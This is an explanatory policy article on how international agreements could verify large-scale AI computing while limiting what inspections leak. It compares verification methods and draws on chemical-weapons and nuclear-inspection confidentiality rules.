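A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information on average, and only about 0.08 bits if everyone already expects a "yes" with 99% confidence. A daily report of chip use to the nearest percent can carry up to 6.7 bits, or about 600 bits over a 90-day quarter. A single yes-or-no answer at the end of the quarter would carry at most one.

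Short answers give little protection if the inspecting state can choose the questions. It could ask whether chip use was above 50%, then, depending on the answer, above 25% or 75%, and after seven such questions it would know the figure to the nearest percent. The agreement therefore has to fix the questions or limit how many anyone may ask.

The number of bits also doesn't measure how valuable the information is. Whether a laboratory has just finished training its largest model is one bit, and a rival might value it more than a year of temperature readings. Somebody has to judge which facts are sensitive, and a host may not want to tell its rival which ones are.

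### What is ready and what can be filtered

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not been peer-reviewed, describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI computing. A full version of any one might be enough, and several together would make up for one another's weaknesses.

| Method | What could leak | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Anything the chip's maker left a way to extract | Unsolved technical problems, and insecure chips may need replacing |
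| Devices that tap the network | All the traffic, if the device is rigged | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Little from the readings, but more from rerunning jobs to explain them | Needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything an employee knows | Depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are |
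| Interviews | Anything an employee says | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Anything a spy can find | Others can't easily check the findings |

The methods that depend on people need the least preparation and are the hardest to filter. The working paper suggests narrow, non-public whistleblower programmes, but a programme can't control what else an employee reveals once she is talking to a foreign government. The technical methods could reveal much less, but according to the paper, states could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Two governments that wanted an agreement this year would therefore have to accept more exposure than two that could wait.

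### Rules for inspectors and records for hosts

Treaties also include rules on what inspectors may do with what they learn. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives clearance to see its confidential information. Sensitive plans and photographs can be kept locked up at the inspected site. After a challenge inspection, the inspected state sees a draft of the report and can ask for unrelated secrets to stay within the secretariat, which decides whether to agree. If an employee leaks information, the head of the organisation can punish them and, in serious cases, waive their legal immunity, but the organisation isn't liable for the damage.

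Such rules have a fairly good public record. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) quotes a claim in an IAEA report that there had been no substantiated case of unauthorised disclosure since 1970, nor any complaint from a government under inspection. Iran's accusations mean that the claim about complaints no longer holds. The claim about disclosures is the agency's own assessment, and it would not include spying that was never detected.

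Neutral inspectors may matter most between enemies. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) found that international bodies carry out a disproportionate share of inspections in adversarial cases, and inferred that an institution's credibility matters. The finding is preliminary because it comes from a short research project. UNSCOM was an international body, but American intelligence used it as cover. UNMOVIC reduced that danger by preferring its own staff, and Cankaya suggests teams with mixed backgrounds whose members watch one another.

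MIRI's draft treaty provides much less protection. The United States and China would each run their own verification, using declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, and Scher and colleagues specify that the joint technical body would not filter or withhold information from the United States. That removes the risk of an international official suppressing a warning, but it leaves the host relying on its rival's restraint to protect its secrets.

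Reciprocity helped restrain both governments at Votkinsk and Magna, but it works less well if one side has better software for analysing the same data. The host can keep a copy of everything it handed over and use the same kind of software to find out what the rival might have learned. The host could also use this record to decide what to change at the next visit and, if an accusation followed, to check whether the leaked secret had passed through the inspection.

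### What no device can filter

A device can hide what a building contains, but inspectors have to know where the building is to install the device. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how far negotiators can go in limiting what members learn. Members can request a list of the plants that currently handle certain chemicals. The list gives each plant's owner, address and main activities, but not how much the plant can produce.

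Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could check before the army moved them somewhere secret. Inspectors might then not learn where the chips end up, but the chips would still need power and give off heat, which satellites can detect. The inspecting state would also want proof that nobody had opened the container, and any signal carrying that proof could help to locate it. More simply, the researchers advise governments to keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment. Inspections then reveal less, though the site can still be a target.

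No device can show that a country has no other sites, because people can only install one at a site they know about. Harack and colleagues expect governments to use satellites and intelligence operations to check that declarations are complete, so an agreement would still depend partly on spying even if its filters were perfect.

Facts that are harmless separately can also be revealing together. Suppose a government declares that it has 500,000 AI chips and lists the number at every civilian site, but leaves out one military site. If the civilian sites hold 440,000, a rival can work out that the military site holds 60,000. The government could round the total to the nearest 100,000, and the rival would then know only that the military site held between 10,000 and 110,000. But the rounding would also let the government hide up to 50,000 chips above the declared total.
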